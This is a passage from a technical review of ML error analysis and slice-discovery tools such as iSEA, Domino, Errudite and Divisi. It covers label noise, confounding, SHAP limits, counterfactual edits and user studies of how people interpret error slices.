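Muse and colleagues had complete records of the agent's work, which a review classifier doesn't produce. CASPER also can't place a new problem in a slice from its description alone, because the signals exist only after the agent has worked on the problem.

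### Checking a cluster as one would check a rule

To assign new reviews to a cluster, a developer needs the same embedding model and the same fitted slices, and usually gets a probability of membership rather than a rule's yes or no. Domino's formula also needs the review's true label, which a new review doesn't have. If the developer changes the embedding model or the number of clusters, the old slice may no longer exist.

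Using true labels to assign holdout reviews to clusters can also make a cluster's error rate misleading. Suppose a cluster consists mainly of unfavourable reviews that the classifier called favourable. If the program assigns holdout reviews by their labels and predictions, it will put the same kind of mistake in that cluster, and the error rate will be high even if the reviews have nothing else in common. A fair check must assign the holdout reviews without their true labels, as Edisa does with its test texts.

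The description of a cluster can be wrong even if the cluster is real. In an example from *CB-SLICE*, Domino's naming step suggested the word "man" for a group of misclassified photographs of women. *CB-SLICE* instead analyses a classifier that first predicts named properties, such as "medium size", and then bases its answer on them. The explanation then uses properties that the answer depends on, but someone has to supply the list of properties and train a special classifier.

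For an ordinary text classifier, the developer can turn a cluster's description into a condition. If a cluster seems to contain sarcastic complaints, the developer can use a language model to answer "Is the writer being sarcastic?" for every review in a fresh sample, then compare the error rates of the two groups, as for any other rule. If the error gap remains, the slice no longer depends on the clustering, although its exact boundary depends on the language model's answers. If the gap disappears, the description may have been wrong, the cluster may have arisen by chance, or the language model may be bad at recognising sarcasm.

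## Why a real error pattern may not show the cause

A slice can keep its high error rate on fresh data and still leave the developer unsure what to repair. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that iSEA's rules don't reveal the underlying reason for the errors. Suppose new data has ruled out chance for the refund reviews. At least five explanations remain:

| Explanation | Example | Likely repair |
|---|---|---|
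| The word misleads the classifier | it takes "refund" as a sign of a complaint, even in "got my refund the same day" | training examples that use the word both ways |
| The word marks a kind of text that is hard anyway | most refund reviews are complaints, and the classifier misses many complaints | work on complaints in general |
| The texts are unlike the training data | the training reviews come from a shop that gave no refunds | more recent or more varied training data |
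| The labels are wrong | annotators marked complaints as favourable by mistake | a corrected test set |
| The task is ambiguous | the product was bad but the refund was quick | clearer instructions for annotators, or a "mixed" category |

Several of these may be true at once. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* looks for causes in what a language model writes before its answer, but it focuses on tasks with more informative outputs than a bare label. For a review classifier, a developer has to work from the inputs, the labels and the classifier's scores.

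### "Island" and the training data

Yuan and colleagues show how someone might do this in two scenarios with invented users. The scenarios illustrate a way of reasoning, but they aren't evidence of what real developers conclude.

In the first example, the travel-writing test, "island" topped the list of error-prone tokens. A developer named Alice has trained the model to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The model is 80% accurate on government documents like those it was trained on, and 72% accurate on travel writing. Only 15 training examples contain "island", so unfamiliar vocabulary looks like a good explanation for the errors.

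The "island" error about a financial center and banks makes unfamiliar material a less convincing explanation, because Alice finds the word "financial" more than 1,000 times in the training data. She concludes that some errors come from unfamiliar material and others from things the model should have learned but didn't.

Neither count is enough to identify the cause. Government documents probably contain few other travel words either, so Alice should compare "island" with words that are equally rare in the training data and equally common in the travel data. If sentences with those words have ordinary error rates, rarity can't be the whole explanation. Before Alice trained the model, DistilBERT, it had also been trained on a large amount of general text, which must have included "island". As for "financial", a thousand sentences with the word may all be about budgets, and none may connect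 a financial center to banks.

Most of the "island" errors occur when the model outputs "neither", which Yuan and colleagues suggest may reflect low confidence. That would fit missing knowledge, because "neither" is a sensible output for a model that has not learned whether Milos is in Africa.

*FailureAtlas* (2025), a study of image generators, attributes an error to scarce data when the slice's share of the training set falls below a threshold, but cautions that adding data may not fully fix it. Alice could test this by retraining the model once with extra sentences about islands and once with the same number of other travel sentences. If both help equally, the word "island" was not the cause of the error.

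### Tweets about "isis" and about women

The second scenario is about the product manager, Bob, and the rules for "isis" and "kim jong un". The training tweets date from 2013 to 2016 and the test tweets from 2017, and both terms are rare or absent in the training data.

The classifier behaves differently on the two slices, so unfamiliarity may not explain both. It has learned a strong association between "isis" and "negative", and leans towards that label even when the tweet is neutral news. It tends to label tweets about Kim Jong Un "neutral", and may lack a strong association there. Bob would need neutral news about ISIS to repair the first slice, and probably tweets with opinions about Kim to repair the second.

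In Bob's comparison of pronouns, Yuan and colleagues conclude from the overlapping 95% intervals that the higher error rate with female pronouns isn't significant. But two intervals can overlap even when the difference is significant. If each group had 500 tweets and the error rates were 35% and 29%, the intervals would overlap, at about 31% to 39% and 25% to 33%, even though a direct test of the difference would give a p-value of 0.04. Even a clearly significant difference wouldn't show the cause, because tweets that mention women may also differ in subject or tone.

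### What word attributions measure

Bob's evidence about "isis" comes from a chart of SHAP values. Earlier, the Shapley calculation divided a slice's error rate among its conditions. SHAP applies it to the words of a single text, giving each word a value for its contribution to the classifier's score for a class, such as "negative". In each tweet, iSEA keeps the three words with the largest values, positive or negative. For each word, it then counts the tweets in the slice where the word raised the score and those where it lowered it.

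This calculation doesn't use the true labels. Suppose 100 tweets mention ISIS, 70 of them truly negative and 30 neutral, and the word pushes all 100 towards "negative". The chart shows a single bar of 100, which doesn't separate the 70 tweets where the push helped from the 30 where it may have caused a mistake. Bob could draw one chart for the classifier's errors and another for its correct answers, but even a difference between them would show only what the classifier responded to. If the labels of the 30 neutral tweets were wrong, the SHAP values would be the same.

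The chart also counts every word in the top three equally, whether it affected the prediction slightly or strongly. And when words tend to occur together, it isn't obvious how much each one contributed. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) lists sensitivity to correlated features as a known limitation of Shapley-based explanations. If "isis" nearly always appears with "attack", the score for "isis" may partly reflect the effect of "attack".

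*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) goes further by constructing simple models for which exact SHAP scores are misleading. The scores can give weight to a feature that doesn't affect the prediction, or rank it above one that does. These artificial cases don't show how often a chart like Bob's would mislead. Practical software adds further error because it usually approximates the scores, since an exact calculation for a 20-word tweet would involve about a million combinations of words.

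### Faults in the data

An error pattern can come from the labels rather than the classifier. When Hedderich and colleagues used PREMISE on the named-entity tagger, the error patterns included the words "God", "Jesus" and "Samuel". The new collection of texts contained unlabelled Bible passages, so correctly marking "Jesus" as a person there counted as a mistake. Other patterns, such as "Wall Street" and the possessive "'s", came from differences in labelling conventions between the new texts and the training data.

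Data can also make a system look better than it is. PREMISE also reports patterns for correct answers. For the picture-question system Visual7W, one such pattern was "clock" with "time". The system has a limited vocabulary, and the expected answer to these questions was usually a stand-in symbol for any unknown word, so the system could score a point without telling the time. It also answered nearly all questions about who took a photo correctly, because the answer was nearly always "photographer". *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* argues that success on a challenge proves competence, whereas a failure can have many causes. These questions are counterexamples to the first claim, and a search for high error rates would miss them because the system gets them right.

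Wrong labels are common in some datasets. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, checked 160 examples from each of four datasets that label whether one text is factually consistent with another. They found wrong labels in 6% to 21% of the examples, depending on the dataset. With corrected labels, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 73% to 83%. The accuracy of DeBERTa-v3, a smaller model trained on examples from the same datasets, fell from 76% to 73%. A model that learns from mislabelled examples may repeat the annotators' mistakes and be marked correct for doing so.

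GPT-4's gain may be somewhat inflated. The experts reviewed only examples where a group of four language models, including GPT-4, disagreed with the original label. Every correction therefore moved a label towards the group's answer, and any mistake the group shared with the annotators stayed in the data.

Wrong labels could explain the whole refund gap. At the error rate of the other reviews, the 600 refund reviews would contain about 58 errors instead of 90. If annotators had mislabelled 32 more refund reviews than usual, and the classifier had been right about all of them, the classifier would be no worse on refund reviews than on the others. Rereading the 90 apparent errors would then reveal at least 32 correct predictions. Rereading some of the predictions counted as correct is also useful, since a wrong label can hide a real mistake.

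The developer can also look up who labelled the reviews, and when. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) proposes a statistical model that separates the effects of the item, the annotator and the circumstances of labelling. If one tired annotator had labelled most of the refund reviews in a single batch, the word "refund" would be a proxy for that batch.

### Texts with more than one right answer

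Annotators can also disagree for good reasons. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tried to separate such disagreement from mistakes. They used 500 sentence pairs from MultiNLI, the same collection as in the "island" scenario. Four annotators labelled each pair and explained every label. At least a month later, they judged all the explanations, including their own, without knowing who had written them.

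The annotators had given the 500 pairs 878 labels, counting each distinct label once per pair. On second reading, 129 of these labels (15%) no longer had the support of anyone who had given them, and Weber-Genzel and colleagues count those as errors. But an average of 1.5 labels per pair remained, so many pairs had more than one defensible answer. The researchers had drawn the pairs from a set chosen for low agreement, so the error rate and the number of labels per pair are both probably higher than in the collection as a whole.

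In one pair, the first sentence states that the price of newspaper preprints "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece", and the second states that they can cost as much as $5. One annotator called this a contradiction and later withdrew the label, but two of the other three accepted the explanation for it. The researchers' rule left "neither" as the only label. A classifier that answered "contradiction" would therefore be marked wrong, although half the annotators found that answer reasonable.

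Wu and colleagues found a similar problem in a collection of questions about pictures, each answered by up to ten people. Questions with more than five different human answers accounted for 29.9% of one system's errors. Developers should check these errors for ambiguity before trying to repair the system. Wu and colleagues suggest that they should probably not count as mistakes, but that goes too far, since a system can give an absurd answer to an ambiguous question.

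### Holding the true class fixed

A word can also have a large error gap because it is more common in a class that the classifier finds difficult. This is an example of *confounding*, in which something related to both the word and the errors makes the word look responsible. Suppose the classifier gets about 16% of unfavourable reviews wrong and 6% of favourable ones, whether or not they mention a refund, and that 90% of refund reviews are unfavourable:

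| True class | Error rate with "refund" | Error rate without "refund" |
|---|---|---|
| Unfavourable | 86 / 540 = 15.9% | 554 / 3,460 = 16.0% |
| Favourable | 4 / 60 = 6.7% | 356 / 5,940 = 6.0% |
| All reviews | 90 / 600 = 15.0% | 910 / 9,400 = 9.7% |

The bottom row has the 5.3-point gap, but within each class the gap amounts to less than one review. The developer should find out why the classifier misses complaints, and extra refund reviews would help with this no more than other complaints would.

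Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, make the same comparison with weights. They give the whole dataset the slice's mix of classes and calculate the error rate again:

0.9 × 16% + 0.1 × 6% = 15%.

This equals the refund slice's error rate, so the difference in classes accounts for the whole gap. The same method works for length or any other recorded property.

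Comparing only texts of the same class doesn't always remove a performance gap between groups, even for a very good model. Pfohl and colleagues show that it is certain to remove the gap only if the groups differ in how common each class is, the texts within a class are alike in both groups, and the model doesn't use group membership. A text classifier can read the word "refund", so the last condition may well fail if that word defines the groups. In their tests on US census data, recorded characteristics explained more of the performance differences between racial and ethnic groups in predicting income than in predicting public health insurance.

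A classifier can still be at fault when the gap disappears within each class. One that labelled every review favourable would get 90% of refund reviews wrong and 37% of the others, but within each class the two groups would have the same error rate. Pfohl and colleagues warn that controlled comparisons can mislead when a model fits the data poorly.

A developer can also hide part of a real problem by holding the wrong property fixed. If refund reviews are hard to classify because disputes take a long time to describe, comparing only reviews of similar length would leave out the effect of that extra length.

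Comparing error rates within classes can also reveal a gap that is not visible in the overall rate. Suppose 500 reviews contain "brilliant", and the classifier mislabels 18 of the 450 favourable ones and 32 of the 50 unfavourable ones. The error rate across all 500 is 10%, the same as the baseline, but among the unfavourable reviews it is 64%, perhaps because many are sarcastic.

Hedderich and colleagues found a real case of this kind by using the correct answer to each picture question as a further condition. Questions containing "when" were associated with correct predictions if the answer was "daytime" or "nighttime", and with errors if it was "morning", "afternoon", "evening" or "lunchtime". The difficulty was in the finer distinctions between times of day, which are harder to see in a picture.

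### Counting the right answers too

Wu and colleagues built Errudite to test explanations like these, and tried it on BiDAF, a 2016 system that answers questions by selecting words from a passage. Four of the ten specialists in their user study suspected that BiDAF tended to pick wrong answers that were similar to the right one, such as the wrong person when a question asked for a person.

The errors seemed to confirm this. In 192 cases, 5.7% of all errors, BiDAF had chosen a wrong answer of the right type. But Errudite also counted the questions that BiDAF got right:

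| Questions | Exactly right |
|---|---|
| All | 68% |
| The answer is a name, date or similar item | 80% |
| The passage also contains other items of that type | 79% |
| BiDAF also chose an item of the right type | 88% |

Accuracy was almost the same with possible distractors as without that restriction. The participants who had believed the explanation rejected or revised it after creating similar groups.

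The table is weaker evidence against distraction than it looks. The 80% figure includes the questions with distractors. If those questions made up 90% of the group, accuracy on the rest would be about 89%, so distractors could still lower accuracy by ten points. The 88% figure is high partly because it leaves out every question on which BiDAF returned an item of the wrong type.

### Removing the suspected cause

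A more direct test is to change the input and see whether the model's answer changes. Errudite makes these changes with search-and-replace rules that can refer to grammar, such as one that replaces "who" before a verb with "what person". For the 192 suspicious errors, Wu and colleagues replaced the wrong answer in the passage with a meaningless "#".

BiDAF then answered 91 of the questions correctly. In another 56 cases it gave a different wrong answer, almost always another distractor. In the remaining 45 it still chose the same place in the passage, including the "#", so something else must have caused that choice. Distractors therefore seem to cause many of these errors, even though BiDAF usually answers correctly when they are present. The test favours this conclusion, because deleting a system's first choice can lead it to give its second, which may be correct, whatever caused the original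 mistake. Deleting wrong answers of other types would provide a useful comparison.

Another explanation was less well supported. BiDAF had treated "1641-1679" as a single word, so it could not give "1679" alone as the year someone died. Wu and colleagues found 26 errors that seemed to have this cause, and a rule that put spaces around the dash applied to 13 of them. Only four of those 13 answers became correct, while five stayed the same apart from the spaces and four changed to another wrong answer.

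Two participants studied the same slice, questions with "why", but explained BiDAF's errors differently. One noticed that BiDAF's answers were too long and reworded the questions to begin with "What is the reason that". Of 151 reworded questions, 46 got shorter answers and 19 got better ones. The other participant removed "because" from the passages, which made the answers worse, and concluded that BiDAF relied on that word. Both explanations may be right, since each accounts for only some of the errors.

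Different edits to the refund reviews would test different explanations. Replacing "I want a refund" with "I want my money back" removes the word "refund" but keeps the topic. If the classifier's error rate falls, the word itself is probably part of the problem. If it doesn't, the developer can try removing the request altogether. The test should cover all 600 reviews, because the error rate on the 90 misclassified ones can only fall or stay the same. With two classes, any edit that changes the classifier's answer to one of those reviews makes it correct, as long as the true class stays the same.

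### When a rewrite changes too much

Some participants in Wu and colleagues' study worried about side effects of the edits. Simple deletion can leave a sentence such as "I want a", which may confuse a classifier for a new reason. Language models write more natural versions but can change the meaning. *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) describes an edit meant to reverse the opinion that a laptop was "easy to use". The result was "bad laptop", which is negative but doesn't mention ease of use.

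An edit can also be incomplete. Replacing "she" with "he" doesn't fully test the pronoun slices if the tweet also contains "Mrs" or "Anna". *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) uses Claude Opus to change pronouns, gendered nouns, titles, first names and names inside email addresses, and Claude Sonnet to judge each rewrite.

Checking edits carefully works fairly well. *UNMASK* (2026) tests suspected shortcuts in text classifiers with edits that a language model has approved. A human reviewer read 100 of these edits and found that 98 had removed the intended feature and 94 had kept the true label. The label stayed the same in 49 of 50 online comments but only 45 of 50 sentence pairs. If one label in ten changes, as with the sentence pairs, and the developer keeps using the old labels, the measured error rate can be off by as much as ten percentage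 points, which is larger than many error gaps.

Even a rewrite that keeps the label may correct typos or tidy the grammar. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, deal with this by rewriting twice. They study reward models, which score the answers of language models, but the idea also applies to classifiers. A language model first removes the suspected cause and then puts it back. Both versions have been through the rewriting process, so comparing them should cancel out its side effects. Here is an invented result for the refund reviews:

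| Version | Errors in 600 reviews | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 90 | 15% |
| Refund removed | 66 | 11% |
| Refund put back | 72 | 12% |

Comparing the first two rows suggests that mentioning a refund adds four points to the error rate, but comparing the last two suggests that it adds only one and that the other three came from tidier writing. In Reber and colleagues' experiments, such side effects strongly affected estimates from a single rewrite, and the double rewrite corrected for them.

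The correction assumes that the side effects are the same, on average, in both directions, and that they add a fixed amount to the score regardless of the property under test. The second assumption is doubtful for error rates, because correcting a typo changes a classifier's answer only if the review was already close to the boundary between the classes, and mentioning a refund may have brought it there.

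## Whether people draw correct conclusions from the slices

Before a developer can act on a slice, someone has to draw a conclusion from it, such as "the classifier fails on reviews about refund disputes". That conclusion also covers reviews nobody has looked at, so it can be wrong even when "refund disputes" describes the slice well. A slice is *coherent* if one description fits most of its members. A conclusion is *correct* if the classifier does worse on the whole group that the description names.

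### Checking 180 hypotheses

Earlier user studies of slice-discovery methods mostly tested whether people could describe the slices. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) also tested whether the descriptions were true.

The model in their study detects objects in photographs. For each of five objects (airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli), the researchers took four slices from each of three sources, for a total of 60 slices. The sources were Domino, which uses a mixture model; PlaneSpot, which clusters photographs by the detection model's representation of them and its confidence; and a baseline of randomly chosen errors.

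Fifteen computer science students with some knowledge of machine learning each looked at 12 slices without knowing which method had produced them. For each slice, a student saw 20 photographs with the model's errors marked, wrote a hypothesis describing one group on which the model seemed to do badly, and selected the photographs that fitted the description. Three students saw each slice, and together the students wrote 180 hypotheses, such as "a photo of people feeding a giraffe".

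To check each hypothesis, Johnson and colleagues used CLIP to rank photographs of the object by similarity to the description, looked through the top 80, and kept up to 40 that matched. They found at least 15 matching photographs for 136 of the hypotheses and left out the other 44. They counted a hypothesis as correct if the model's accuracy on the matching photographs was more than 20 percentage points below its accuracy on a comparison sample of photographs of the same object.

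| | Random errors | PlaneSpot | Domino |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs that fitted the description, out of 20 | 8.8 | 12.8 | 12.9 |
| Correct hypotheses, main analysis | 35% | 49% | 73% |
| Correct, compared with all photographs of the object | 20% | 41% | 53% |
| Correct, with a different way of finding matches | 48% | 67% | 89% |

In the main analysis, only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. The lack of a significant result for PlaneSpot is weak evidence against it, because the study had only 40 to 50 hypotheses per method and would have needed about 170 for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 35% to 50%. Domino would lead the baseline by about 53% to 45% even if all of its excluded hypotheses were wrong and all of the baseline's were right. But each student described 12 slices and three students described each slice, so the hypotheses aren't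 independent. The significance test seems to treat them as independent, which probably overstates the evidence.

The share of hypotheses that were correct depends heavily on how one finds the matching photographs. Across all three sources, it was 51% in the main analysis, but 37% or 68% with the alternative methods. CLIP tends to favour clear, typical photographs. The model found the broccoli in 88% of the 100 photographs CLIP ranked highest, but in only 58% of all the broccoli photographs. The three sources ranked in the same order each time, so their order is better supported than any of the percentages.

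The matching photographs also seem to have come from the test set that the algorithms searched. Some may have been the ones that suggested the hypothesis, which would make the students look more accurate than they would be on new data.

### Why a slice can fit its description and still mislead

Among the Domino and PlaneSpot slices, hypotheses were no more likely to be correct when their descriptions matched more of the photographs. The rank correlation between the number of matching photographs and correctness was 0.06, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. When at least 15 of the 20 photographs matched, 60% of the hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% overall.

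Johnson and colleagues suggest that this happens because the methods look for groups with many errors, so they can pick out the failing members of a group and leave out the rest. Suppose the model misses the giraffe in 17 of 100 photographs of people feeding one, which is its usual error rate for giraffes. A slice with 15 of those failures and five of the successes would have an error rate of 75%, and the description would fit all 20 photographs. A student would reasonably but wrongly conclude that the model has trouble with feeding scenes. Domino is especially prone to this when it gives the true label and the prediction heavy weight in clustering, as it did in this study (γ = 10).

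Coherence and correctness may still be weakly related. With about 85 hypotheses, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.15 to 0.27. The margin of error on the model's accuracy is also about 15 points with 40 photographs and about 25 with 15, so some hypotheses probably fell on the wrong side of the 20-point threshold. Such errors make any real correlation look smaller. A coherent slice may be slightly better evidence than an incoherent one, but someone still has to check the whole group.

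### When three people see the same slice

All three students gave equivalent descriptions for only 10 of the 40 Domino and PlaneSpot slices (25%), including one that they all described as broccoli on pizza. For another 30% of the slices, all three descriptions differed. Even this standard for equivalence was lenient, because two descriptions counted as equivalent if either of two annotators thought so. The annotators disagreed about 22 of the 48 pairs that at least one of them had matched.

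Two students can describe the same slice differently and both be right if it contains two groups and each student describes one. The instructions asked for a single group, but people who could write freely in a pilot study often combined two, such as giraffes in silhouette and giraffes next to a striped animal. When a developer works alone, the conclusion therefore depends partly on who that developer is.

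### From photographs to rules about words

With a rule, there is less room for this kind of selection. "Contains refund" covers all 600 refund reviews, including the 510 that the classifier got right, so the 15% error rate describes the whole group. (Part of that rate may still be luck.)

But the problem can return when someone reads the examples. iSEA lists the misclassified documents first, so a developer who opens the refund slice and reads 20 reviews will see 20 errors. If 15 of them mention a delivery, the developer may conclude that the classifier fails on refunds for deliveries, even though the same share of all refund reviews may mention a delivery. Showing a random mix of errors and correct predictions would make this mistake less likely.

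People also generalise beyond the words in a rule. In Yuan and colleagues' travel-writing scenario, Alice starts from the rule "contains island", reads some of the errors, and decides to train the model further on geographical knowledge. But the rule's error rate is evidence only about sentences containing the word "island". Suppose the model gets 40% of 200 such sentences wrong. Another 800 sentences require geographical knowledge but don't mention an island, and the model gets the usual 28% of them wrong. The error rate for all 1,000 geographical sentences is then 30.4%, only slightly worse than average. The "island" slice would still be error-prone, but "fails on geography" would be a poor description of the problem. Alice could check this by having a language model mark every sentence that depends on geography and comparing the error rates.

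Sivaraman and colleagues cautiously interpret one of their own text rules in a similar way. Prompts with words about enforcement led to two unsafe responses far more often than prompts with "law" or "laws". They suggest that people may judge responses about breaking the law as less unsafe when the prompt doesn't mention law enforcement. It is also possible that many prompts with the word "law" are harmless legal questions. We can't tell from the error rates of the two word groups which explanation is right.

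### What three engineers did with iSEA

There is little direct evidence about what people conclude from rules on text. Yuan and colleagues interviewed three research engineers at one software company who specialize in language processing. Each engineer thought aloud while using iSEA to work out where and how a sentiment model for tweets goes wrong. The sessions lasted 45 minutes, including a tutorial.

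All three engineers finished the task and used every part of the tool. They spent most of their time reading the tweets and the word attributions. Two named the list of rules as one of the most useful features, and two built concepts from words they had seen in the rules. The rules therefore influenced what the engineers tested next, which helps if the rules are sound but otherwise wastes time. All three also wanted to test concepts related to bias, such as race or gender, which the automatic search would not have built.

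Other things besides the rules about prepositions caused confusion. One engineer thought the screen showed a lot of different statistics and suggested grouping them. Two expected that other users wouldn't know terms such as "SHAP value" and "subpopulation". Two liked a map that placed similar tweets near each other, but weren't sure how they would use it.

Yuan and colleagues don't report checking whether the engineers' conclusions about the model were correct, and they didn't compare their tool with another one or with simply reading the texts. They acknowledge that they may have overgeneralised from three interviews.

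### What 13 data scientists did with Divisi

The evaluation by Sivaraman and colleagues was larger, but it used tabular data, not text. Each of 13 data scientists spent about an hour using Divisi to explore the airline survey, which covers 129,880 passengers and 22 features. In the first task, they looked for the kinds of passengers who tended to be dissatisfied; 57% of all passengers were. In the second, they looked for the mistakes of a model that predicted satisfaction with an error rate of 4.8%. They thought aloud and chose findings to present to the airline.

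Nine of the participants had analysed subgroups before, but none had used a tool made for it. Eight said that Divisi would make it easier to narrow down which variables to study. Four had expected flight delays to matter and were surprised that delays seldom appeared in the rules. One of the four then wrote a rule for long delays and compared it with the rules on the list.

Six participants wrote their own rules to test ideas. Nine used a map of how the slices overlap, and six of those used it to drop slices that covered nearly the same passengers. One went from five slices to three this way. Another thought the chosen slices were representative until the map showed how many errors lay outside them.

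These are sensible ways to work, but the conclusions could still be wrong. One participant switched a rule between economy and business class and concluded that in-flight service matters less to economy passengers. The survey can show that dissatisfaction is less closely related to service ratings in economy class, but not what those passengers care about, because the two groups may also differ in flight length or reasons for travelling.

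Five participants wondered whether some features had appeared in the rules by chance or through spurious correlations. Divisi calculates the displayed error rates on data it didn't search, which helps with chance patterns but not with correlated features. Sivaraman and colleagues didn't compare Divisi with another tool, and they leave to future work whether such findings lead to better models.

Users' opinions of a tool don't show whether their conclusions are correct. *CLEAR* (2025) presents an error-analysis tool that uses a language model as the judge, and reports 12 participants' views on how useful the tool was and how it compared with their current approach. Wu and colleagues report that the ten specialists who tried Errudite rated their confidence in their own findings at 4.0 out of 5 on average. The specialists were even more confident, at 4.8, that they had faithfully reproduced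 a published error group, although their versions differed so widely that they can't all have been right.

### What a test on text would have to measure

The closest controlled test on text is a user study by Hedderich and colleagues. Word patterns helped participants find a known difference but did little to stop them from reporting false ones. Some participants missed the true difference even when shown the pattern. The person who judged the answers didn't know which participants had seen a pattern. However, participants did not have to work out where a classifier fails.

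A test of error rules would have to turn each conclusion, such as "fails on geography", into a question that can be answered about any text. Annotators who can't see the classifier's predictions would answer it for new texts, including some that don't satisfy the original rule. The conclusion would count as correct if the error gap for the texts it describes exceeded a margin set in advance.

The 20-point threshold for the photographs would be too strict for many text rules. It would rule out any conclusion about refund reviews, where the gap is 5.3 points, however strong the evidence that the gap is real. A lower threshold requires more data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 10% to 15%, you need about 700 labelled texts inside the group and as many outside it.

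The test would also need a group that spends the same time reading random errors, like the baseline for the photographs. Another group could read a random mix of errors and correct predictions. Some of the rules should be false leads, with high error rates in the search but ordinary ones in a large fresh sample. If participants explain these as readily as the real ones, a convincing explanation is poor evidence that a rule is real.

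Researchers need to score participants' explanations of the errors separately, because a participant can identify an error-prone group and still be wrong about why the classifier fails on it. To check these explanations, researchers could plant a known cause in the training data, or edit the texts to remove the suspected cause and see whether the errors go away.

It would also be useful to know whether people can tell which of their conclusions are doubtful. In a questionnaire, Johnson and colleagues asked their students to estimate the model's accuracy on the group they had described and to rate their confidence in that estimate. Researchers studying text rules could ask the same two questions and check whether the more confident estimates were closer to the measured accuracy.
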